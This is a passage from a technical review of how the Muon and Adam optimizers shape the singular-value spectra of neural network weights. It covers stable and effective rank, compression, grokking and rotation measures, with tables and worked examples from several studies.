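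Three more studies compared the optimizers. Qu and colleagues trained a matched pair of mid-sized language models. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) used small transformers with and without MLPs. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) used networks that classify three-dimensional shapes.

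| Study | Models trained with both optimizers | Data | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | NanoGPT, 160M and 0.7B parameters | FineWeb (web text) | Effective rank from squares, normalized entropy, energy of the top ten directions, quartile ratio |
| Qu and colleagues | NanoChat, 561M | FineWeb-Edu (educational web text), about 11B tokens | Stable rank, normalized entropy |
| Ndubuaku and colleagues | Transformers with and without MLPs; 24M parameters at matched size | SYNTH (synthetic text rich in reasoning) | Stable rank |
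| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Olmo2-1.4B and Llama3-1.8B architectures, trained from scratch | FineWeb-Edu, 16.8B tokens for Qwen3-0.6B | Stable rank divided by the maximum possible rank |
| Stupariu and Manolache | EGNN, PointNet, DGCNN | ModelNet40 (3D shapes) | Stable rank, effective rank from plain singular values |

### Higher rank under Muon

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison on web text. They trained each 160-million-parameter configuration with ten random seeds and tracked four measures of the spectrum for each group of matrices: the effective rank, the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, the share of energy in the top ten directions, and the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the squared singular values.

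Under Muon, the value and output matrices and every MLP matrix had higher entropy and effective rank, less energy in the top ten directions and a smaller quartile ratio than under Adam. The difference appeared at the start of training and lasted. Models with gated MLPs, in which an extra matrix controls how much of each hidden unit passes through, gave the same result, and the 0.7-billion-parameter models also had higher entropy and effective rank under Muon. Wang and colleagues also report, in a single sentence, that Muon made the query and key matrices more isotropic.

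Muon's rank curves barely differed between seeds, while Adam's varied a lot between seeds and fluctuated during training. A single Adam run can have an unusually high or low rank, so comparisons based on one run per optimizer are less reliable. Similar rank curves across seeds also do not mean that the seeds produced the same singular directions.

Qu and colleagues compare one run per optimizer. Both models have 20 layers and a residual stream of width 1,536, and were trained on the same data for 21,400 steps. Stable rank and entropy were higher under Muon for queries, keys and values, each measured separately, and for the MLP layers. The models scored about equally well on CORE, an aggregate of language benchmarks, with 0.21 for Muon and 0.19 for Adam.

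Qu and colleagues also found nearly flat spectra under Muon when they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with Adam, using LoRA. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix and learns a correction $BA$, here of rank at most 8. The stable ranks of $A$ and $B$ were about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam. The normalized entropy was 0.98 to 1.0 under Muon and 0.80 to 0.95 under Adam, which corresponds to effective ranks of 7.7 to 8 and 5.3 to 7.2. The spectrum of $A$ is almost flat before training, since a random 8 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 7.3. $B$ starts at zero, so its spectrum comes from the updates alone. Still, the eight singular values of each matrix after one epoch of fine-tuning are weak evidence about the spectrum of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix after a full pretraining run.

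Among these transformer studies, only Ndubuaku and colleagues report an explicit ratio between the optimizers. They found that the stable ranks of the query and key matrices were two to three times higher under Muon than under AdamW, in models with and without MLPs. In the attention-only models, the output matrix showed a similar difference. The value matrix had about the same stable rank under both optimizers.

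They also followed the spectra over training. The stable ranks of queries and keys settled within the first quarter of the run, at a level that depended on the optimizer. For the matrices that write to the residual stream (the MLP's output matrix, or the attention output matrix in models without MLPs), stable rank kept rising while the learning rate was constant and fell somewhat when the learning rate decayed at the end. The measured flatness of these matrices therefore depends on the checkpoint. Even after a matrix's stable rank settles, its singular directions may still be rotating.

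Ndubuaku and colleagues had expected flatter spectra under Muon because each step can move a singular value by at most the step size. They point out that this limits how far singular values can drift but doesn't predict the gap they measured. The limit is also very loose. At their learning rate of 0.02, 30,000 steps in the same direction could raise a singular value by 600, which is more than enough for a strong top direction to form.

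The effect extends beyond transformers. Stupariu and Manolache trained three networks that classify point clouds, including one (EGNN) whose architecture guarantees that rotating a shape also rotates the network's internal features. Muon's weights had higher stable and effective ranks at most trainable layers of all three networks, including every layer of EGNN. For each network and optimizer, they analysed the checkpoint whose accuracy was closest to the average over four seeds. Muon's networks were also more accurate, by 5.2 percentage points for EGNN, 2.7 for PointNet and 2.0 for DGCNN, so the networks being compared differ in accuracy as well as rank.

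Liu, Su and colleagues also compared spectra in 2025, in the paper that introduced Moonlight, Moonshot's mixture-of-experts model. Qu and colleagues describe that result as similar to their own, but at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues see it as fundamentally different from theirs, because Liu and colleagues pooled matrices with different roles, focused on mixture-of-experts models and did not study how Adam's spectra vary with the seed. Pooling could hide differences like the one Ndubuaku and colleagues found between value and output matrices.

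### Low stable rank in the same kind of weights

Dolatabadi and colleagues asked whether developers can compress Muon-trained models by dropping their weak singular directions. They trained a 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B model and tracked the normalized stable rank of its weight matrices throughout the run. This is the stable rank divided by the matrix's smaller dimension, and it equals 1 when all the singular values are equal.

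Under Muon, the normalized stable rank of the weight matrices stayed far below 1. In the MLP it was somewhat higher than under AdamW, which agrees with the other studies, and the other matrices followed a similar pattern. The optimizers differed most at the start of training. Under AdamW the stable rank dropped sharply and then stabilized, while under Muon it stayed high for a few hundred steps before settling at a lower level.

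Dolatabadi and colleagues then checked two large released models trained with Muon, Moonlight (16 billion parameters) and Kimi K2. In both, the stable ranks of various weight matrices were a small fraction of the maximum. These are the only measurements in the five studies from models at that scale. Because Dolatabadi and colleagues had no versions of these models trained with AdamW, they could not isolate the optimizer's effect.

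The normalized stable rank has a simple interpretation. If a matrix has $n$ singular values, then

$$\frac{\text{stable rank}}{n}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is the average squared singular value divided by the largest one. The top singular value is therefore $1/\sqrt{s}$ times the root-mean-square singular value, where $s$ is the normalized stable rank. At $s=0.04$, for example, the top value is five times the typical one.

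Comparing a trained matrix's normalized stable rank with 1 overstates how much training has concentrated its spectrum, because most weight matrices begin as random numbers and already start below 1. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a normalized stable rank of about 0.25, so its top singular value is twice the typical one. A matrix four times as long as it is wide starts at about 0.44. A trained square matrix at 0.2 would be hardly more concentrated than random noise, while one at 0.01 would have a very strong top direction.

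One possible explanation for why flat updates produce weights so far from flat is the persistence argument from the background section, that a direction the updates push the same way at every step outgrows one whose sign keeps changing. Wang and colleagues analysed a case in which the weights come out almost flat. Their model is a single linear layer that stores $K$ facts, with orthonormal vectors for the questions and for the answers, exactly as many dimensions as facts, and weights that start at zero. They prove that Muon's update is then nearly the same matrix at every step, the sum over all facts of the answer vector times the transposed question vector, plus a small correction. Every fact therefore grows at the same rate, however rare it is in the data.

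Real layers may not meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues tested the orthogonality assumption on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 facts and found average angles close to 90° between the corresponding vectors. This is weak support for the assumption, because vectors can share a strong common direction even when their average cosine is small, as in the earlier example of 1,024 unit rows.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the link between updates and weights directly with NuMuon, an optimizer that keeps only the top $k$ directions of each Muon update and gives them equal strength. The value of $k$ controls the rank of the update, and NuMuon is the same as Muon when $k$ is at its maximum. Smaller values of $k$ gave weights with lower stable rank and usually gave models that lost less quality under compression. Because only the update rule changed, this is good evidence that Muon's full-rank updates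 are one cause of the higher stable rank of its weights.

Another measurement is harder to interpret. It compares the 64 strongest output directions of the key matrix with those of its update. Under Muon, the two subspaces stayed far apart throughout training, while under NuMuon they were closer. But an exact Muon update has equal singular values, so it has no 64 strongest directions. In practice, the directions selected depend on numerical error or on the small differences in singular values that approximate orthogonalization leaves behind. The update's subspace is therefore almost arbitrary, and one would expect its distance from the key matrix's subspace to be large and nearly constant.

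### One spectrum, two descriptions

A 512 × 512 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 511 singular values of 1 has a larger version of the spectrum from the background section. Its energy is $100+511=611$, and the top direction holds $100/611$, or 16%, of it. The stable rank is $611/100=6.1$, about 1.2% of the maximum of 512. Judged by stable rank alone, the matrix looks strongly low-rank.

The effective rank gives a very different impression. With squared singular values, the top direction gets probability 0.164 and each of the others 1/611, so the entropy is

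$$-0.164\ln 0.164+\frac{511}{611}\ln 611=0.296+5.365=5.66,$$

and the effective rank is $e^{5.66}$, or about 288. With plain singular values, the top direction gets only $10/521=0.019$ and the effective rank is about 498. The normalized entropy that Wang and colleagues use is 0.91, and the quartile ratio is exactly 1. By these measures, the matrix is close to isotropic.

Three other spectra with 512 singular values put these numbers in context. The values for the random matrix are the limits for large matrices.

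| Spectrum | Stable rank | Effective rank (squares) | Effective rank (plain) | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 equal | 512 | 512 | 512 | 0.2% |
| Random Gaussian matrix | about 128 | about 311 | about 412 | 0.8% |
| One of 10, 511 of 1 | 6.1 | 288 | 498 | 16% |
| One of 20, 511 of 1 | 2.3 | 66 | 474 | 44% |

The bottom two rows resemble a matched pair of runs, with the spike of 10 standing in for Muon and the spike of 20 for Adam. Every rank measure is higher in the "Muon" matrix, as in the measured comparisons, and its stable rank is 2.7 times higher, within the range that Ndubuaku and colleagues found for queries and keys. Yet both matrices have a clear top direction, and the gap between the first and second singular values is wide enough to keep that direction stable.

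The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to a spike. The effective rank from squares is nearly the same for the random matrix and the matrix with a spike of 10, although their stable ranks differ by a factor of 21. The effective rank from plain singular values is higher for the matrix with the spike than for the random one, and doubling the spike lowers it by only 5%. The ranks that Stupariu and Manolache compute from plain singular values therefore mostly measure the bulk of the spectrum.

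A low stable rank doesn't imply that a matrix has a good low-rank approximation. In the matrix with a spike of 10, the top six directions hold only 17% of the energy, and it takes 451 directions to reach 90%. Low stable ranks therefore don't justify Dolatabadi and colleagues' inference that a few directions can accurately approximate Muon-trained weights.

Their compression tests suggest that the bulk matters. They used three methods that split each matrix into two thinner ones and keep the directions that matter most, in some cases with further adjustment to data. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. On Llama3-1.8B at a compression rate of 40%, SVD-LLM raised perplexity from 15.39 to 26.39 for the Muon model and from 18.75 to 27.94 for the AdamW model. Dobi-SVD raised it to 20.44 for Muon and 28.83 for AdamW. Both models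 collapsed under ASVD, the simplest method, with perplexities of 1,444 for Muon and 719 for AdamW.

At a compression rate of 20%, ASVD raised the perplexity of the Muon-trained Qwen3-0.6B from 19.20 to 29.87. If the weights were low-rank in the ordinary sense, removing so little should have done much less harm. NuMuon's models, which have lower stable ranks, degraded far less. On Llama3-1.8B at 40%, ASVD raised perplexity only from 17.56 to 20.56. These tests measure the spectrum indirectly, because the compression methods also depend on the inputs each matrix receives.

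### The value projection

The studies disagree over the value matrix. Ndubuaku and colleagues found the same stable rank under both optimizers, while Qu and colleagues found a higher one under Muon. However, Ndubuaku and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they summarize their result in an appendix as flatter spectra under Muon everywhere.

Wang and colleagues report spectra for the value and output matrices as one group, so their result doesn't settle the question. A large change in the output matrix could account for the group's higher rank even if the value matrix stayed the same. Ndubuaku and colleagues found this pattern in their attention-only models.

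Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Ndubuaku and colleagues let eight query heads share four sets of keys and values, which halves the number of rows in the value matrix, whereas Wang and colleagues gave all four attention matrices the same size. The corpora also differ. If Wang and colleagues are right that Muon's advantage lies in learning rare facts, Muon might flatten the spectra less on a reasoning-heavy synthetic corpus than on web text. These studies test neither explanation directly. Qu and colleagues' result also rests on one Adam run, and Adam's spectra vary between seeds.

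The difference could also come from how each model splits its OV circuits between the value and output matrices, since the same circuit can be split in more than one way. One training recipe could leave most of a circuit's imbalance in the value matrix and another could leave it in the output matrix, even if the two heads compute exactly the same thing. The disagreement might then be only about how the weights are stored.

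The natural next step is to compute the spectrum of each head's OV circuit, because these studies report spectra of the stored weight matrices, which usually combine many heads. Ndubuaku and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints, including one from each quarter of a run, so others could do this without training new models.

### Differences between runs besides the optimizer

Muon and Adam need different settings to train well, so even careful comparisons change more than the update rule.

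The most obvious difference between the models is the loss they reached. After 10,000 steps, the ungated 160-million-parameter models of Wang and colleagues had a validation loss of 3.5654 under Muon and 3.9242 under Adam. The Qwen3-0.6B models of Dolatabadi and colleagues reached perplexities of 19.20 and 25.39, respectively. A model that has learned more may have a higher rank for that reason alone. Ndubuaku and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each combination of optimizer and architecture. After 30 billion tokens, their losses under Muon and AdamW differed by only about 0.002, so a difference in loss is unlikely to explain the two- to threefold difference in queries and keys.

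Learning rate and weight decay affect how much of the random starting matrix survives training. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates and turned weight decay off for both optimizers, so their final weights are the full initial matrix plus the accumulated updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues used Muon with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1. If decay follows the update rule given earlier, it shrinks the initial matrix by a factor of roughly 500 over their 8,000 steps. Random matrices have fairly high rank, so the two recipes could produce spectra of different flatness even with the same optimizer.

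The recipes also differ between the optimizers within the Qwen3 experiment. Dolatabadi and colleagues list no weight decay for AdamW, and they decayed AdamW's learning rate along a cosine curve while keeping Muon's constant for a long stretch before a short final decay. They chose these schedules because a benchmarking study recommended them. That makes sense for getting good models out of both optimizers, but it complicates the comparison of spectra. The late contraction that Ndubuaku and colleagues saw shows that the schedule can change the rank of some matrices.

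Normalizing queries and keys affects how to interpret the spectra of the query and key matrices. Wang et al., Qu et al. and Ndubuaku et al. all normalize queries and keys before the dot product, as do two of the three architectures that Dolatabadi et al. trained. Since normalization cancels the scale of a head's queries, a single head with large weights can lower the stable rank of the combined query matrix without affecting the output, much as in the earlier example with 32 heads. Ndubuaku et al. could not easily compare with an unnormalized model, because training diverged at the tuned learning rate when they removed the normalization.

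Kimi K2 is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest transformers. Ndubuaku and colleagues found the same regularities at every size they tested, from 6 to 87 million parameters. The matched comparisons in the five studies all use models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so we can only extrapolate the size of the optimizer's effect in the models that interpretability researchers most want to study.

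A flatter spectrum also doesn't measure how much a component gains from Muon. Muon flattens the spectra of query and key matrices, but using it on them has little effect on the loss. Wang and colleagues trained models with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. Muon on queries and keys alone lowered the loss from 3.9242 to 3.8925, while Muon on everything else lowered it to 3.5858, close to the 3.5654 of full Muon.

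### How flat each kind of matrix is

| Matrix | Rank under Muon compared with Adam | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Higher; two to three times in the small models of Ndubuaku and colleagues | High for the direction, moderate for the size |
| Value | Higher in one matched pair, unchanged in small models | Low |
| Attention output | Higher; two to three times in attention-only models | Moderate |
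| MLP input, gate and output | Higher in three studies, though only somewhat in Qwen3-0.6B | High for the direction |

For queries and keys, the measured normalized stable rank is two to three times higher under Muon than under AdamW. This makes the top direction stand out modestly less, because the ratio of the top singular value to the typical one shrinks by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. If the top value is ten times the typical one under AdamW, it is about six or seven times the typical one under Muon. These numbers treat an average over layers as if it were a single matrix, and individual layers may differ a lot.

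The attention output matrix probably changes by a similar amount, but the ratio was measured in models without MLPs, where this matrix is the only path from a layer to the residual stream and has to store more of the model's knowledge. The evidence for the value matrix is compatible with no effect. The evidence for MLP matrices is the most consistent across studies. It also shows most clearly that the effect is limited, because Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the stable ranks of these matrices were well below the maximum throughout training.

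Except for the nearly flat LoRA matrices of Qu and colleagues, which have only eight directions, none of these matrices comes close to the flat case in which singular directions are arbitrary. In pretrained weights, a low stable rank guarantees that the top singular value is large compared with the typical one, but not compared with the next one. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1 has almost the same stable rank as a matrix with six singular values of 4.1 and the rest equal to 0, yet the six equal directions are as arbitrary as those of any flat matrix. The measures in these studies cannot distinguish such cases. Doing so requires the individual singular values near the top of each spectrum, which show the gaps between them.

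## Effective rank as a diagnostic across checkpoints

Researchers also track the effective rank of a spectrum across checkpoints to diagnose training. They often take a steady fall as a sign that the network is learning features, because its weights concentrate on a few useful directions. A sudden fall can suggest that the network has begun to generalize. If the rank falls too far, they suspect collapse, where a layer can no longer pass on varied information. A low final rank suggests that developers can compress the model. These rules of thumb come mostly from networks trained with SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) or Adam.

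### Rank curves before Muon

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. They trained the image classifier with SGD and momentum and the other three with AdamW. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank generally fell, and stronger weight decay made it fall further. They also trained a simple MLP on images with either true or random labels. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but the inner layers had a much higher rank when the labels were random and could only be memorized.

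This version of effective rank is the entropy of the unsquared singular values, without the exponential, divided by the number of singular values. A matrix with 128 equal singular values scores 0.038 and one with 512 scores 0.012, so scores are comparable only between matrices of the same size.

The closest link between rank and generalization comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training set and only much later, often abruptly, begins to solve new examples. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the modular addition data, using AdamW and strong weight decay as in an earlier study by Nanda and colleagues. The validation loss dropped just as the weight matrices became low-rank. Without weight decay, neither change occurred during the run. When they trained on 90% of the data without weight decay, the network generalized and had low-rank weights from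 early on. They caution that high-rank solutions might also generalize.

Later work suggests that the timing is less reliable. In a balanced-brackets task from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), the top three singular values of the query matrix started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, weight decay had reduced the second to below 0.001 in one run, while the first was still 1.24. But the gap between them was small when the network generalized and kept growing long afterwards, so in this task the rank-one structure was a consequence of grokking and continued weight decay. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), weight decay likewise drives the weaker singular values towards zero in several grokking tasks. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards low rank, which speeds up grokking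 in some settings. According to the paper, a rank drop before generalization doesn't prove causation, and the optimizer's own spectral bias still needs to be separated from the effect of the penalty.

### Grokking under Muon

*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) proposed that replacing AdamW with Muon shortens the delay before generalization. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested this on addition modulo 97 with a one-layer transformer, using AdamW for the embedding in every run. Models trained with Muon first reached 95% validation accuracy after 1,856 steps on average, and those trained with AdamW after 2,372. The largest singular value at that point was 5.5 under Muon and 15.9 under AdamW.

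The two optimizers may also have found different solutions. In the known solution under AdamW, the network represents numbers by sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Each frequency takes up two directions, so the weights are low-rank. In Wang's runs, AdamW's embedding concentrated on a few frequencies, while Muon's spread almost evenly over all of them. With modulus 97 there are 48 frequencies, so a solution that used them all could fill 96 of the model's 128 dimensions, while one that used five would need only ten. A network trained with Muon might therefore generalize without the drop in rank that accompanies grokking under AdamW.

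That prediction is untested because Wang did not measure effective rank, and the evidence for a different solution is weak. Wang argues that Muon's even spread cannot be left over from the random initialization, because the embedding changed by about 99% of its initial size under both optimizers. But weight decay that shrank the initial embedding to 0.6% of its size, without changing its shape, would also produce a change of about 99%.

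Muon could also hide a rank drop by working against weight decay. Adam gives a weak direction of the momentum a weak step, so decay can shrink the weights there to almost nothing. Muon raises that step to nearly full strength. Suppose every step has size $s$, weight decay removes a fraction $d$ of the weights per step, and the updates are random outside one consistent direction. The random part then settles at a typical singular value of $s/\sqrt{2d}$, and the consistent direction reaches $s/d$. With $d=0.001$, these are about 22 and 1,000 step sizes. In a 512 × 512 matrix, the stable rank would be about 1.3, but the effective rank computed from unsquared singular values would still be about 320. A plot of only the effective rank would show no collapse, although one direction is 45 times as strong as the typical one. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, because grokking experiments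 often use the whole training set at every step, which makes updates less random.

It is also unclear which moment of a grokking run to compare a rank curve with. AdamW first reached the threshold at step 2,372 but stayed above it only from step 4,488. In the same comparison, Muon stayed above the threshold from its first crossing, but in Wang's separate learning-rate sweep, Muon at the same learning rate became stable only at step 4,744, against 6,044 for AdamW. On modular subtraction, Muon reached the threshold later than AdamW and failed in one of five runs.

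### One exponent in the update changes the curve

Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, vary the step that makes Muon different from gradient descent. If the momentum has the decomposition $USV^\top$, their optimizer uses the update

$$US^pV^\top .$$

Setting $p=1$ gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and $p=0$ gives Muon. Most of their experiments use $p=1/3$, which reduces a ratio of 1000 between singular values to 10. For the small matrix in the background section, it reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.44.

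In models trained from scratch with Muon, the effective rank stayed relatively high and declined slowly. With Muon^p, it dropped sharply at the start and kept falling throughout training. Both measurements used plain singular values and were averaged over modules. Anyone who took a falling effective rank as a sign of feature learning would conclude that the Muon^p model was learning more.

The losses do not support that conclusion. In pretraining, Muon reached a lower loss than Muon^p. The same was true when Dong and Sawin replaced the usual approximations with exact singular value decompositions, so approximation error does not explain the result. Muon^p did better when the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on a legal text collection, ending with a perplexity of 2.491, compared with 2.578 under Muon. When a 360-million-parameter model was fine-tuned in another experiment,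 the validation losses for different exponents differed by at most 0.01.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the rank curve measures weights or updates. It defines effective rank for a general matrix and captions the curve as module rank, which suggests weights, but the surrounding text refers to the geometry of the updates, and an appendix cites the curve as evidence about Muon's updates. If the curve measures updates, much of the difference follows directly from the exponent. If it measures weights, it is consistent with the NuMuon experiments, where lower-rank updates gave lower-rank weights. In either case, the optimizer can change the curve's shape as well as its height.

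*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking in pretraining. The experiments trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with exponents 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, without weight decay and with a separately tuned learning rate for each. Once training was stable, an exponent of 1/4 beat Muon. The best amount of flattening therefore depends on the setup, and a target rank taken from one recipe may not suit another.

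### Separating rotation from changes in singular values

A rank curve responds only to changes in singular values, so it misses any rotation of the singular directions. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) measure how much of an update changes the singular values and how much rotates the directions. They start from the isospectral manifold of a weight matrix, the set of all matrices with the same singular values. Moving along this manifold changes only the singular directions.

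Let $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ be the weights and $Z$ the update. A small movement along the manifold has the form

$$U(A\Sigma-\Sigma B)V^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are skew-symmetric, meaning that each equals minus its own transpose. Their diagonals are zero, so the matrix in brackets also has a zero diagonal. If the singular values are distinct and non-zero, its off-diagonal entries can take any values. To split the update, one therefore writes it in the singular basis of the weights, $\tilde Z=U^\top ZV$. The diagonal entries of $\tilde Z$ change the singular values, and the off-diagonal entries rotate the directions. The share of the update's energy that goes into rotation is

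$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum_i \tilde Z_{ii}^2}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde Z_{ij}^2}.$$

For a 2×2 diagonal weight matrix with entries 2 and 1, adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries gives $\rho=0$. The singular values become 2.1 and 1.1, and the singular directions don't rotate. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries instead gives $\rho=1$. The top direction turns by 5.7°, while the singular values change only slightly, to 2.01 and 0.99.

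In a large matrix, $\rho$ is almost always close to 1. A random update to a 768 × 768 matrix has 1/768 of its energy on the diagonal, so $\rho$ is about 0.9987. Goyal and Ramkumar therefore plot $-\log(1-\rho)$ to make small differences visible.

The split is exact only for infinitely small updates, and it becomes inaccurate when the gap between singular values is small. If the singular values are 1.01 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the same off-diagonal update still has $\rho=1$, but it changes them to 1.105 and 0.905. Goyal and Ramkumar assume distinct singular values, which nearly every trained matrix has, but the gaps must also be large compared with the update. They may be too small in the dense bulk of a weight spectrum, so the measure is more informative about a well-separated top direction.

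### Rank and loss come apart

Goyal and Ramkumar applied this measure to an optimizer that flattens only part of the momentum's spectrum. One version sets the singular values above a threshold to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, and the other sets only those below the threshold to 1. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 0.8 billion tokens of web text with each version, as well as with Muon and with AdamW.

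| Optimizer | Final validation loss | Effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 | Stays high |
| Flatten all but the strongest directions | 3.309 | Like Muon's |
| AdamW with warmup | 3.396 | Falls strongly |
| Flatten only the strongest directions, low threshold | 3.425 | Falls more than under AdamW |
| Flatten only the weakest directions | 3.772 | Like Muon's, except for barely trained MLP output matrices |

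AdamW ended with a much lower effective rank and a much lower loss than the optimizer in the last row. This is strong evidence against judging models from different optimizers by their rank. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that keeping the spectrum flat is easy and does not determine the loss.

The isospectral measure helps explain the rank curves. Every optimizer put more of its update on the diagonal than a random update would. AdamW and the version that flattened only the strongest directions concentrated the diagonal part on the leading singular directions of the weights, which strengthened directions that were already strong. Muon spread the diagonal part almost evenly across the singular directions.

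Flattening the momentum's strongest directions by setting their singular values to 1 gave more rotation than Muon in a convolutional image classifier, but less in the language model. This is because the singular values that mattered in the image classifier were mostly above 1, so flattening shrank them, while those in the language model were all far below 1, so flattening amplified them. In both networks, the weights kept a flatter spectrum when the strongest directions of the momentum took up less of the update.

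These results also complicate the idea that a changing rank shows features being learned. Goyal and Ramkumar started all output matrices at zero. A single exact Muon step turns such a matrix into a multiple of the momentum's polar factor, whose singular values are all equal if the momentum has full rank. The matrix then reaches its maximum effective rank after one batch, before the model has learned much. Under AdamW, the effective rank of the same matrices rose throughout the run and was still rising at the end.

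Collapse is also hard to diagnose from weight rank when the optimizer raises that rank by construction. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) focuses particularly on Muon because orthogonalizing an update gives more weight to less explored directions. That may well help a network that is losing rank, but a high weight rank after switching to Muon doesn't show that the layer now uses those directions.

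### The rank of gradients

The rank of the gradient avoids some of these problems, because Muon doesn't flatten the gradient itself. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) measures this rank for a modified version of Muon that treats the length of each row of a weight matrix as a separate variable, updating the lengths with Adam and the rows' directions with Muon.

Lion and colleagues sampled eight minibatch gradients at each measured step in a 124-million-parameter model and averaged their effective ranks. Muown's gradients had a higher effective rank than Muon's throughout training, for every type of weight matrix they reported. Muown also reached a lower perplexity at every model size. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached 9.57, against 9.82 for the best stable Muon run. Lion and colleagues think the higher rank partly explains the lower perplexity.

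The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the Muown gradient is taken with respect to the row directions. This removes the component along each row and rescales the rows, which alone can change the rank. The experiment also doesn't show the rank of the weights, since an optimizer can receive a high-rank gradient and still build weights with a strong top direction.

More useful for weight spectra is their formula for the largest singular value:

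$$\sigma_1^2=(\text{length of the longest row})^2\times(\text{alignment of the rows}).$$

The alignment factor equals 1 when the rows are orthogonal and grows when they point the same way. In a 500-million-parameter model trained with Muon, $\sigma_1$ grew with the length of the longest row, while alignment rose briefly at the start and then stayed bounded. When Lion and colleagues froze the row lengths, $\sigma_1$ no longer grew steadily. A falling stable rank under Muon can therefore come from a few neurons whose rows grow faster than the others. The top direction may then describe those neurons more than a feature shared across the layer.

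### Compressibility

Yunis and colleagues tested the link between rank and compression by deleting half of the singular directions from every matrix except the last layer. Networks that kept the top half performed almost as well as the full ones. This test is milder than it sounds, because the top half of the singular values holds 89% of the energy even in a large random square matrix. It holds only 50% when all the singular values are equal, and 58% in the spectrum with one singular value of 10 and 511 of 1.

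Deleting the same number of directions can remove far more energy from a Muon-trained matrix with a flat bulk than from one with a decaying spectrum. The heavy losses that Dolatabadi and colleagues saw when they compressed Muon-trained models are consistent with this. A developer can test whether a checkpoint is compressible by truncating it at several ranks and measuring the loss.

### The level of a curve and its timing

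The level of an effective-rank curve clearly depends on the optimizer. The timing of its changes can be more comparable across optimizers, mainly where the learning-rate schedule causes them. Goyal and Ramkumar found that the effective rank of the gradient rose for every optimizer while the learning rate fell, because the leading singular values shrank and the bulk stayed the same. In the image classifier of Yunis and colleagues, the spectrum changed abruptly around a tenfold cut in the learning rate. A bend that coincides with a change in the learning rate is therefore weak evidence of a change in what the network has learned, whatever the optimizer.

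The early part of the curve is less comparable across optimizers. Muon's gradients reached a high effective rank quickly, while AdamW's took a few hundred steps. Warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, raised the final weight rank under AdamW but did not change it under Muon. No study here has measured the same rank curve for grokking under both optimizers, so whether the timing carries over is unknown.

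### Recalibrating the curves

A rank curve from a Muon-trained model needs a reference curve from a run with the same optimizer, architecture, data and schedule. Rank can still be informative within one optimizer. In Goyal and Ramkumar's experiments, rank and loss did not move together across optimizers, but adding warmup to AdamW gave both a higher final rank and a lower loss (3.396 instead of 3.468). One reference run may be enough for Muon, whose curves barely differ between seeds, but Adam needs several. If a released model has no matched run, only changes between its own checkpoints can be compared.

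For a matrix that starts with random entries, the plot should also show effective rank as a ratio to its value at initialization. This ratio is undefined for a matrix that starts at zero. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix gives a reference in both cases, because it keeps their sizes but destroys the relations between rows and columns. For example, the earlier spectrum with one singular value of 10 has a far lower stable rank than a random matrix of the same size, but a higher effective rank when computed from plain singular values, so its top direction is stronger and its bulk flatter than expected by chance.

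Researchers should therefore plot at least one measure of the top of the spectrum (the stable rank or the gap between the first two singular values) and one of the bulk. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) computes effective rank from squared singular values, while Yunis and colleagues used plain ones, so two grokking curves can differ in scale for that reason alone. The singular directions need their own curve. Yunis and colleagues compared each pair of input and output singular directions with the same pair at the end of training by multiplying the dot product of the two input directions by that of the two output directions. The top pairs settled earlier than the lower ones. Where singular values are nearly equal, comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing individual directions.

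Because Muon limits how far the weights can move between two checkpoints, the growth of the top singular value also shows how consistent the updates were. If it has grown by nearly the sum of the step sizes, after correcting for weight decay, the updates must have pushed along nearly the same direction at almost every step. Growth of 1% of that sum could come from mostly inconsistent updates.

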